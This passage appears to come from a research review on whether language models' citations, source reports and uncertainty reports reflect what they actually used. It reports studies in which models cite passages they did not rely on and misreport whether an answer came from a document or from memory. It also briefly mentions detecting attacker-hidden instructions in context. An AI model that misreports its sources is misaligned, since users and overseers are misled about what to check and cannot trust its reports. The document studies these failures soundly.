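When a citation moves to the passage with the added words, the model is evidently sensitive to wording. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that this might not be unfaithfulness. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage contains part of the answer, so the model may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

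Even an unfaithful citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. The added words would then move the citation to the cartoon, even though the answer came from the passage about Ledger. A model might also remember Ledger's name and choose its citation by comparing meanings. That citation would be post-rationalized, but the added words would not change it. The experiment therefore tests how a model chooses a passage to cite. Finding out where the answer came from requires a different experiment.

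Some evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other had a similar sentence that didn't answer the question. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the likelihood of the model starting a citation relative to ending the sentence.

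The question contained the word "Uganda" in both prompts, yet copying the activations at that word could restore or disrupt the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question if it also appears in the document, and uses this match to decide whether to cite. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose its citation by a shortcut that runs in parallel with answering.

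This is only suggestive, since they studied one model and did not trace how it produced the answer. They also used randomly chosen sentences as the irrelevant documents, so a matching name in these prompts was usually a good sign that the document was relevant. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital.

### Removing text from the context

A more direct way to test whether a model used a document is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish "contributive" attribution, which looks for the text a model used, from "corroborative" attribution, which looks for text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence, contributive attribution can identify that sentence even though it doesn't support the answer.

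ContextCite takes an existing answer and works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a shortened context by giving each sentence an even chance of removal.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would give the same answer with this context. The model doesn't need to write a new one.
4. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit a formula that predicts *p* from which sentences remain.

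The formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* remains and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, which is why 32 repetitions can be enough even for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their method, ContextCite, with others by removing the sentences each method scored highest and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives, including methods based on attention and on similarity of meaning. In tests where an attacker hid instructions in the context, it ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

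Removing a document to test whether the model used it works less well when the model could get the answer elsewhere, as Trinh and colleagues' example of a memorized programming fact showed. Suppose a local history gives 1907 as the year a bridge opened, and the model answers 1907 with probability 0.95 with the history and 0.90 without it. The history gets a low score because removing it lowers the probability by only 0.05. That score is right as a measure of whether the model needed the history, but the model may still have copied the year from it, even though it could probably have answered from memory.

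Repeated information causes a similar difficulty. If ten sentences give the same year, the answer may change only when all ten are missing. Each random removal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking out all ten, so the chance that any of 32 removals does so is only about 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the formula's predictions on removals that were not used to fit it. They also note that a statement can depend on the context indirectly. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the previous sentence, so removing the document that gives the birth year may not affect the stated age.

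*ProvenAI* (2026) also removes documents to measure their influence, which it scores separately from the correctness of the answer and the accuracy of the citations. It counts a document as influential if removing it changes either the answer or the citations. Every cited document meets that definition, because the model can't cite a document that has been removed. Counting only changes in the answer would be a better test of whether a document was used.

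### Changing a fact in the documents

Changing a fact in the passages, unlike removing it, makes them conflict with the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classed the new answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

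On ASQA, a set of factual questions, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. These citations pointed to passages that no longer contained the value in the answer.

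This experiment also shows how often removing passages can miss a model's use of them. Qwen2.5 7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, so removing the passages would have left those claims unchanged. Yet when the passages changed, the model switched to the false value in 191 of the 220, following the documents instead of its memory. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite's scores to tell whether answers came from memory or from the passages, the AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance.

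The measured rate depends on how believable the false value is, as the next table shows.

| Change to the year | From memory, Qwen2.5 7B | From memory, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason to reject a passage that puts an event in an impossible year, so results from the larger changes partly reflect reasonable doubt about the source. Abbas and colleagues regard the smallest change as the closest to a test of where the answer came from. With the standard change of 18–40 years, the 14-billion-parameter model objected to the source in about a quarter of cases but still gave the source's false year. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages.

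Even a small change to the document makes it conflict with the model's memory where the two had agreed. A model that used the original passage might reject the altered one, and a model that first answered from memory might switch to the altered passage. The test shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. Applying that result to the original answer assumes that the model relied on the same source when they agreed.

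Small editing mistakes can matter too. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title of a passage whose text gave another year. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software that checks if a passage supports an answer could pick out the answers from memory. It did no better than chance, even when it examined only the cited passage. They attribute this to a structural problem, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because none of the passages Qwen2.5 7B cited for its 35 answers from memory contained the value in the answer. A careful reader would have noticed the wrong year, so the result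 mainly shows that the software was poor at comparing numbers.

### Training models to cite what they used

Removal can also serve as a training signal. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if the cited text alone makes the model's statement likely and the rest of the context does not:

reward = ln *p*(statement | only the cited text) − ln *p*(statement | everything except the cited text)

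If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 2.2. If the model knows the fact and both are 0.9, the reward is zero, and citing an irrelevant sentence gets about the same reward as citing the supporting one. The method therefore gives the least guidance when the model could have answered from memory.

Chuang and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. Its citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when it also generated several candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward concerns whether the model used the cited sentences, but GPT-4o calculated the citation score by judging whether those sentences supported the statements. The results therefore don't show how many more citations were faithful.

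Rewarding a model for sentences that the passages support can have side effects. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), training Qwen3.5 9B with this reward raised the copied share of its answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut their average length from 74 words to 14. A copied sentence may well have a faithful citation, since it came from the document that supports it, but a model that only copies is much less useful for questions that need several passages.

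Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their test to reinforcement learning and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the added words. This would discourage models from citing by matching words, but it wouldn't teach them to distinguish a document they used from another that supports the same answer. A model might also learn to give less weight to the ends of passages, because the added words always appear there.

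In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train a model to say it used supplied information only if it would rarely give the same answer without that information. The rule is clear, but it treats a document that reinforces what the model already knows as having had no influence.

Abbas and colleagues put the same false value in every passage, so their test can't show which passage a model used. Training could avoid this limitation by altering the facts so that each passage gives a different year for the bridge. The year in the answer would then identify the passage the model used, and the reward could depend on whether the model cited it. But the passages would contradict one another, and a model might learn to cite faithfully only when passages conflict.

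## What does a model rely on when it says where its answer came from?

After a model has answered, a user can ask it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The model's reply is called a source report, and a wrong one can mislead the user about what to check. If the model copied a misprinted date from a local history but reports that it already knew the date, the history seems to have independent confirmation.

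In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines a model's report of where its answer came from. They changed the model's stored state after it had answered but before they asked about the source, so the change could affect the report but not the answer.

### The key-value cache

In a language model, a token's activations depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. At every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key *k* and a value *v*, and stores them in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. A later token has a third vector, the query *q*, which the model compares with the stored keys. Earlier token *i* gets a weight *a*ᵢ proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*n*), where *n* is the length of the vectors, and the later token receives

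Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The keys therefore determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values determine what information it contributes.

The keys and values that the cache stores for a word depend on the text before it as well as on the word itself. In the question "What is the capital of France?", the keys and values for "France" differ depending on whether the conversation began with a document about Paris or one about snow. Researchers can therefore keep every visible word the same and change only the state that the model computed while processing those words.

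### Three hypotheses

Afendulev and colleagues consider three ways in which a model could produce a source report:

- **It re-reads the document.** When asked about the source, the model checks whether the document contains its answer. Changing the document after the answer should then change the report.
- **It judges the answer against its memory.** If the model remembers that the capital of France is Paris, an answer of "Tokyo" must have come from the document. The report should then depend only on the answer and the model's memory.
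- **It reads a trace left while answering.** Copying the cache for the question and answer from one conversation to another should then change the report to match.

The researchers tested OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote a given book. Each conversation began with a one-sentence document. The alternative documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy cache entries between conversations without misaligning them. In the prompt, they told the model to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After answering, the model had to label its source as "context" or "knowledge".

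| Document | Expected answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report matched these expectations. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except when OLMo 3 7B read an irrelevant fact. Then 81–82% qualified, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer.

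### Changing the document after the answer

In the first experiment, a model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. All four models still reported "context" every time. Likewise, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting the true sentence about Paris never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context".

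The models could quote the new document on request in every eligible run, so they had access to it. Evidently, they were not comparing their answer with whatever document was currently in the context. The result was almost the same with Wikipedia paragraphs adapted from the DYNAMICQA dataset, where 98.4–100% of "context" reports stayed the same after a false paragraph was deleted or replaced.

The original document could still have influenced the report, because the cache entries for the question and answer already contained information from it by the time the researchers edited the document.

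### Transplanting the cache

The second experiment used pairs of conversations with the same question and answer but different documents. For example, the model answered "Paris" in both conversations, but it reported "context" as its source after reading the true sentence about Paris and "knowledge" after reading the sentence about snow. The researchers copied the question-and-answer entries from the first conversation into the second and then asked about the source. The model reported "context", although its document was still about snow. Copying the entries in the other direction made it report "knowledge", although the sentence about Paris was still in its context.

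Every eligible report from all four models changed in this way. Transplants between conversations with the same type of document changed no reports. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2–100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

The transplant changed neither the words of the answer nor the model's weights, so the second hypothesis cannot explain the change by itself. In a further test, the researchers took models that had read and answered "Tokyo", and replaced only their question entries with those from a conversation about snow. OLMo 3 7B then attributed the false answer to its own knowledge 90.4% of the time, and Qwen3 8B did so every time. The larger models did so less often, at 68.3% for OLMo and 25.8% for Qwen.

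Afendulev and colleagues reject re-reading and judging as complete explanations, but they leave open that a model might combine either with a stored trace. An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests such a combination for a related kind of report. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the beginning of its reply. Changing the cached entries for the user's question could reverse the model's answer, even when they made the change after the reply. They infer that the model compares a stored intention with the reply when asked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment in which adding a concept to Claude's activations before an inserted word made the model more likely to accept that word as intentional.

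### Steering the report and the answer

A transplant replaces the whole state of the question and answer. To find out which part matters, Afendulev and colleagues looked for directions in the two smaller models' caches. At each layer, they took the average value vector for conversations with a supporting document and subtracted the average for conversations with an irrelevant one. After the model had answered, they steered it by adding or subtracting α times this difference.

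They fitted the directions on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. Steering at α = 3 reversed 98.9–100% of reports across the four types of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

This is a large push, three times the average difference between the two types of conversation. At α = 1, steering reversed between 0% and 42.6% of reports.

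An experiment with unamplified values gives better evidence of what the report ordinarily depends on. The researchers fitted directions for the keys in the same way. They transplanted the donor conversation's question-and-answer entries but kept the recipient's original component along each direction, much as Shih and colleagues exchanged authority values between prompts. Transplants that had changed every report now changed only 1.1% of OLMo's and none of Qwen's. Transplanting only the donor's components along these directions changed 97.9% of OLMo's reports and 100% of Qwen's. When, as a control, the researchers instead held fixed other parts of the cache that accounted for a similar amount of the difference between conversations, the transplant still changed 100% of OLMo's reports and 94.7% of Qwen's. For these pairs of documents, a small part of the cache accounts for nearly the whole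 effect.

Applying the same value directions while the model is answering can also affect the answer. The researchers used α = 2 and always steered against the instructions. When the prompt told the models to follow a false document, steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered answer. When the prompt warned that the document might be wrong and told the models to prefer their own knowledge, steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%. The state behind the report is therefore at least related to the state that affects which source the model uses.

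### Evidence available or evidence used?

The trace might record that the document contained an answer, or that the model took its answer from the document. Most of these experiments don't distinguish the two, because the supporting documents supplied the answer and the irrelevant ones could not. Steering the model while it answers doesn't distinguish them either, because a signal that a relevant document is available could itself make the model more likely to use it.

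The location of the trace also doesn't show whether it records what the model used to answer or only what was available beforehand. In three of the four models, transplanting the question entries alone changed 75–100% of reports, while transplanting the answer entries alone changed 0–3%. But the researchers' question entries run up to the start of the answer, so they include the computation that selects its first word and could record use as well as availability.

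Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping a false document fixed and changing the instructions, so that the model used the document in one conversation and its memory in the other. They then subtracted the effect of the same change in instructions with an irrelevant document. The resulting direction, applied only to the answer's values, removed "context" reports after false documents 72.1% of the time in OLMo and every time in Qwen. However, it rarely made Qwen report "context" when the document was irrelevant or neutral. The model's answers also differed between the two conversations (for example, "Tokyo" in one and "Paris" in the other), so the direction may partly represent the answer rather than its source.

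The problem is clearest when a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France and the fact also appears in the document. The model answers "Paris" and reports "context" as the source. That report may be true, or the model may have recalled the answer from memory and detected that the document matched it. The experiment doesn't show which happened, and the probe that Brink and colleagues trained to identify an answer's source can't either.

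The share of runs that passed the filter, 92–100%, therefore doesn't measure accuracy. The expected reports are well founded for the other three documents, since a sentence about snow cannot supply "Paris" and a model is unlikely to recall "Tokyo". For the true sentence, the researchers simply expected "context" and excluded runs with a different report. With only two labels, the models also could not report that both sources had contributed.

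There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to ordinary retrieval. The researchers used one wording of the source question, turned off Qwen's reasoning before the answer, and tested steering only on one-sentence documents.

### Testing reports by removing a source

Researchers can test some of a model's claims about its sources by removing one source and seeing what the model does. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with text and images instead of documents and memory. They gave ten models both inputs and asked what answer each input would support alone. Then they ran the models with only one input and compared the new answers with the earlier ones.

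One task was to list a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Two others presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. The table shows how often the models' statements implied each claim and how often their behaviour supported it.

| Task | Claim | Stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Only the text is enough | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Film genres | Neither input alone is enough | 14.3% | 38.0% |
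| Whether a function is even or odd | Either input is enough | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow through a network | Either input is enough | 88.3% | 54.6% |

The models overestimated how well they could do with one input. Some of this gap may exist because the researchers asked for explanations in one prompt and tested behaviour with another. They compared several ways of matching the explanations to the behaviour and reported the smallest gap.

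Models also predicted poorly how an input they had not yet seen would affect their answers. For the typical model and condition, restoring the missing input changed 70.1% of answers on the film task, but the models predicted a change in fewer than 10% of cases. A change to any genre in the list counted, so some changes may have been minor. The prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input added nothing, which may have discouraged predictions of change. When the researchers removed this remark for two models, the rate of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still usually too low.

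These results don't measure how accurately a model reports whether its answer came from a document or from memory. The method could test a model's claim that it had needed a document, but it couldn't settle the Paris case.

### Source monitoring in people

Psychologists have long studied how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined, an ability called reality monitoring. An early study, *Fact and fantasy* (Johnson, Taylor and Raye, 1977), examined whether events people generate in their own minds affect how often they think outside events occurred.

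According to the source-monitoring framework, which grew out of this research, memories carry no label for where they came from. People infer the origin from features of the memory, taking sensory detail as a sign that they perceived something and traces of mental effort as a sign that they imagined it. The inference can fail when these features are misleading. For example, if people hear some words and imagine others in the same speaker's voice, they are more likely to claim later that they heard the imagined ones.

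In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested 45 people with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The participants saw or heard either the whole pair or only the first word, and had to supply the second themselves when it was missing. Later they received the first word and judged whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or not come across the pair in the experiment. They were more likely to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, which psychologists call externalization, than the reverse.

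### Did the model read the word or produce it?

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted this task for six models: two versions of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, two with 27 billion, Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model. Each model received either a complete word pair, whose second word it had to copy, or a first word and a blank to fill. It then judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal". This question has a definite answer, unlike the Paris case, because a model that receives a blank must produce the word itself.

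The researchers varied when the model had to make this judgment:

- In the **Single-Turn** condition, the model gave the word, rated how closely the pair was related, judged the source and stated its confidence in one reply.
- In the **Trial-Chain** condition, it did the same four things over successive turns.
- In the **Episodic-Chain** condition, it first completed 10 or 20 pairs. It then saw only the first word of a pair and had to judge the source of the second. In half of these conversations, it also received feedback on whether each response was correct.

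In the first two conditions, every model identified all of its own words as internal, but accuracy on the supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B was right 94.4% of the time in Single-Turn and every time in Trial-Chain, while Gemma 3 12B was right only 47.9% of the time in Trial-Chain.

Some of these errors began before the source judgment, when a model failed to copy the supplied word. Gemma 3 12B failed to copy it in 63.2% of Single-Turn trials. If a model replaces the supplied word with one of its own, "internal" arguably describes its answer correctly. But copying failures don't explain all the source errors, because in Trial-Chain, Gemma 3 12B usually copied the word correctly, yet it identified the source of only 53.5% of the words it copied correctly.

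Accuracy was much lower after a delay. Without feedback, the models on average correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. With feedback, the averages were 56.5% and 56.7%.

| Episodic-Chain condition | Supplied words called external | Own words called external |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% |

Feedback removed the difference in accuracy mostly by making the models answer "external" less often for both types of word. The gap between the columns, which reflects how well the models distinguished the two types, fell from 14.8 to 13.2 percentage points.

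The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Ranjan and colleagues measured discrimination with *d*′, which corrects for a preference for one answer and is zero at chance. Most models scored near zero without feedback, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. With feedback, Llama's score after ten pairs rose to 2.28, whereas Gemma 3 12B's was −0.95, meaning it tended to give the wrong answer. Stated confidence was little help in finding errors, because average confidence in right and wrong judgments differed by only 0.001 points on a six-point scale across the delayed tests.

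Without feedback, the models resembled people in attributing too many of their own words to an outside source, but the two tasks are not equivalent. The people could no longer see the original pairs. The models' earlier turns remained in the conversation, including the blanks, so a model that went back to the right pair could have found the answer. (The researchers left the software's limit on context length at its default, and the models may have lost early pairs if a conversation exceeded it.)

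The models' poor performance after a delay is consistent with Afendulev and colleagues' evidence that source reports don't come simply from re-reading. If a report depends on a trace in the cache, the right trace may be harder to find among twenty word pairs than immediately after a single answer. This explanation is untested, because Ranjan and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states. Repeating the cache transplants after a delay could test it.

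The human research also suggests that the trace could be a cue rather than a record of the source. The model might, for example, infer the source from how well the document matched the question. That inference would usually be right when only one source has the answer. In the Paris case, the model would report "context" whether it had copied the answer or remembered it.

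## Can models say which kind of doubt they have?

In a doubt report, a model states how unsure it is and why. Such a report is useful mainly because the reason suggests a remedy. Two benchmarks test whether models can name the reason for their uncertainty, but neither includes false documents.

### ConfuseBench

In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduce ConfuseBench, a set of 650 questions that a model may fail for one of three reasons: it lacks a document it needs, the question exceeds its ability, or the question is ambiguous. They took questions from five existing datasets, which cover general knowledge, expert and technical advice, and the use of software tools. They labelled the questions as follows:

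1. Give a model the question and the right documents. If it still fails, the label is "ability".
2. If it succeeds, remove some of the right documents at random and add newly retrieved ones. If it now fails, the label is "documents".
3. For the label "ambiguity", take questions that are already ambiguous, or have GPT-4o remove key details from clear ones. For the rewritten questions, the model must fail at first and succeed once it receives a clarification.

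The researchers then showed six models each question with its documents and asked why the question was hard to answer. The models chose between searching for more documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The table shows how often they chose correctly, first overall and then for each label.

| Model | Overall | Documents | Ambiguity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 19% | 76% | 20% |
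| DeepSeek V3 | 45.9% | 7% | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2% | 39% | 70% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.8% | 12% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.5% | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.4% | 12% | 85% | 14% |

A model that always chose "ambiguity" would score 38.5% overall, so most of these models did only slightly better. (The figures for the three labels imply a lower overall score for some models, about 41% for GPT-4o, but the preference for "ambiguity" is too large for this to matter much.)

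Irrelevant documents caused some of these errors. One question was when Troye Sivan's song "Lost Boy" came out, but the documents were about a song of the same name by Ruth B. The model responded with a request to clarify which singer was meant, although the question named Sivan. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on the documents being relevant than on the question being clear. In other words, it has too little source doubt, so it treats a clear question as ambiguous.

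The models' tendency not to report their own limits is harder to interpret. The prompt listed an ambiguous question and unsatisfactory documents as possible problems, but not the model's own inability to answer. The third option was to reason step by step "if deeper thinking is required", which does not clearly indicate a lack of ability. The results were also sensitive to the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4o's score to 57.4% and Mistral's to 54.0%, but lowered Qwen2.5 72B's to 50.5%.

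An indirect method worked better than asking the model outright why it was uncertain. The model first writes a follow-up question about the source of its uncertainty. If this merely rewords the original question, the researchers attribute the uncertainty to a lack of ability. Otherwise, they supply an invented answer to the follow-up question and prompt the model for a different one. If the follow-up question is "Which city?", the model can easily replace New York with London, which suggests that the user needs to clarify. If the question concerns a fact the model hasn't learned, the model tends to repeat the invented answer, which suggests that it needs a document.

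This method raised GPT-4o's overall score to 60.6% and Llama's to 54.8%. It also reversed GPT-4o's bias, so the model recognised 62% of the missing documents but only 36% of the ambiguous questions.

### UA-Bench

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, divide uncertainty into two categories. "Data uncertainty" means that the question has no single objective answer because it is ambiguous or lacks information. "Model uncertainty" means that the question has such an answer, but the model can't find it without help. They test models without documents or tools on UA-Bench, their benchmark of over 3,500 questions from six datasets.

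The data-uncertain questions have fixed labels. They include mathematical problems with a missing condition and questions such as what people born deaf hear when they think. The "model uncertain" label depends on the model being tested, and is correct for any answerable question that the model fails. This is sensible because it avoids ConfuseBench's problem that a question too hard for one model may be easy for another.

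The prompt explains both labels and tells the model to use one of them unless it is very confident of its answer. Ren and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each label. For "data uncertain", let *t* be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels correctly, and *f* the share of its failed answerable questions that it wrongly gives the same label. The score is

F1 = 2*t* / (1 + *t* + *f*)

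The score for "model uncertain" works the same way, with the two sets of questions swapped. A model that labelled everything "data uncertain" would score 66.7 on that label and 0 on the other. One that chose labels by coin toss would score 50 on both. Some of the results look much less impressive against these baselines.

| Model | Factual, data uncertain | Factual, model uncertain | Maths, data uncertain | Maths, model uncertain |
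|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Of the 18 models tested, eight averaged below 50 across the two labels on factual questions, and nine on mathematics. All of them are now well behind the strongest models. A model can score low on "model uncertain" either by wrongly attributing its uncertainty to the question or by giving confident wrong answers. A model that used the label for 20% of its failures, and never misused it, would score only 33.3.

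Ren and colleagues read the responses and found that models reported their own limitations as flaws in the question, and the reverse. One question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Another problem, about two people making chocolates, omits a production rate. Models introduced symbols for the missing quantity and then attributed the difficulty to their own inability to work it out.

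Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model could make this distinction. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most factual questions correctly (32.3%), but GPT-4o, which answered 10.4% correctly, was much better at recognising its own failures. Ren and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason may make it more inclined to treat every problem as solvable. The evidence is mixed. The reasoning versions of all five Qwen3 models scored lower for "model uncertain" on mathematics, but three of the five scored higher on factual questions.

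The researchers also trained two small models to report their doubt better. They used only mathematical problems, some with a condition removed and others rewritten to be extremely difficult. A model earned one point for a correct answer or a correct label, earned nothing for wrongly using "model uncertain", and lost one point for any other error. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning, the score for "model uncertain" rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on mathematics. The improvement carried over to factual questions, where the score rose from 35.6 to 54.1. Accuracy stayed about the same. When the researchers trained the smaller model, Qwen3 4B, only on answerable problems, its score for "data uncertain" on mathematics fell from 68.6 to 21.4.

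### What the categories leave out

"Model uncertainty" corresponds to memory doubt when the questions are factual, but "data uncertainty" is not the same as source doubt. In UA-Bench, the "data" are the question itself. ConfuseBench does supply documents, but they are missing or irrelevant rather than false.

| What is wrong | Kind of doubt | ConfuseBench label | UA-Bench label |
|---|---|---|---|
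| The document is false | Source doubt | None | None |
| The document doesn't bear on the question | Source doubt | Documents | None |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Memory doubt | Documents, if they are also missing | Model uncertain |
| The model reasons badly or misreads a good document | Neither | Ability | Model uncertain, if it reasons badly |
| The question is unclear | Neither | Ambiguity | Data uncertain |

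ConfuseBench's "documents" label combines the two doubts. A question gets this label only if the model fails with incomplete documents, which means its memory couldn't fill the gap either. Both problems have the same remedy, another search, so a system that only has to choose its next step may not need to separate them. It would need to if it had a history book with a misprint but remembered the fact correctly.

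Neither benchmark offers a label for a contradiction between a document and the model's memory. For such contradictions, Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the sources or passing the matter to someone else, but ConfuseBench lists neither option. Ren and colleagues treat their two labels as mutually exclusive, though they acknowledge that a model may know too little to notice that a question is flawed. Doubt about a source and doubt about the model's own memory can occur together, and a model that must pick one label can't report both.

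### Explanations after a conflict

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata studied real contradictions between a document and a model's memory. As in the three-regimes experiment, the measure of memory strength was the popularity of a question's subject. The study used 200 questions, half about the most famous subjects in PopQA and half about the most obscure. It tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice because each was run with and without a separate reasoning stage.

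The model answered questions under four conditions. In two of them, one for famous questions and one for obscure ones, the prompt included the model's earlier answer and then a source that contradicted it. The other two covered all the questions. In one, the model had to answer only from the document, and in the other, it had to answer from its own knowledge after a warning that the document might contain errors. Each time, the model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave its final answer.

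Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs of responses to obscure questions in which a model followed the document in the conflict condition but answered correctly when told to use its own knowledge, or the reverse. If the written reasoning determines the answer, that reasoning should differ noticeably within each pair.

The paired explanations differed little in meaning. Their similarity scores averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the same model gave the same answer in both conditions and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. One question asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965, and the document called him a politician. Claude mentioned the comet and Seki's guitar teaching in both responses, but in one it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

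The similarity score shows that most of an explanation is background that does not change with the answer, not that models misreport which source they followed. Two explanations about the same astronomer will naturally repeat the same facts, and the remark about a second Tsutomu Seki explains why the answer changed. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, so that the prompt's wording would not create artificial differences. But those phrases were the most likely to identify the source a model followed.

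The sample is also small, with 3 to 13 pairs per model. GPT-4o was the only model whose explanations were significantly less similar when its answer changed, a result based on 12 pairs. In the models with a separate reasoning stage, the hidden reasoning changed more than the explanation shown to the user, mainly because of 13 pairs from Gemini.

### Does confidence track knowledge?

The confidence ratings contained some information about memory. Models usually rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and about 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, popularity did not predict confidence, but models were slightly more confident when they had answered the same question correctly without a document. The correlation was 0.134, so this knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence (0.134 squared).

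In the conflict condition, models with lower confidence were also more likely to adopt the document's answer. Jeripity Venkata links these findings by arguing that a model that has learned the fact is more confident and therefore less likely to adopt the document's answer.

Part of this chain follows from the scoring, which counted a response as resisting the document only if it gave the correct answer. Wrong answers kept from memory went into a third category, along with hedged and invented answers. This category made up 22–51% of responses to obscure questions in the conflict condition, and the main analysis excluded it. In a further analysis that included these responses, their average confidence was 3.70, between 2.98 for following the document and 4.42 for resisting it. The relationship between confidence and choice therefore still holds, but it is weaker evidence that models know when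 to trust their memories.

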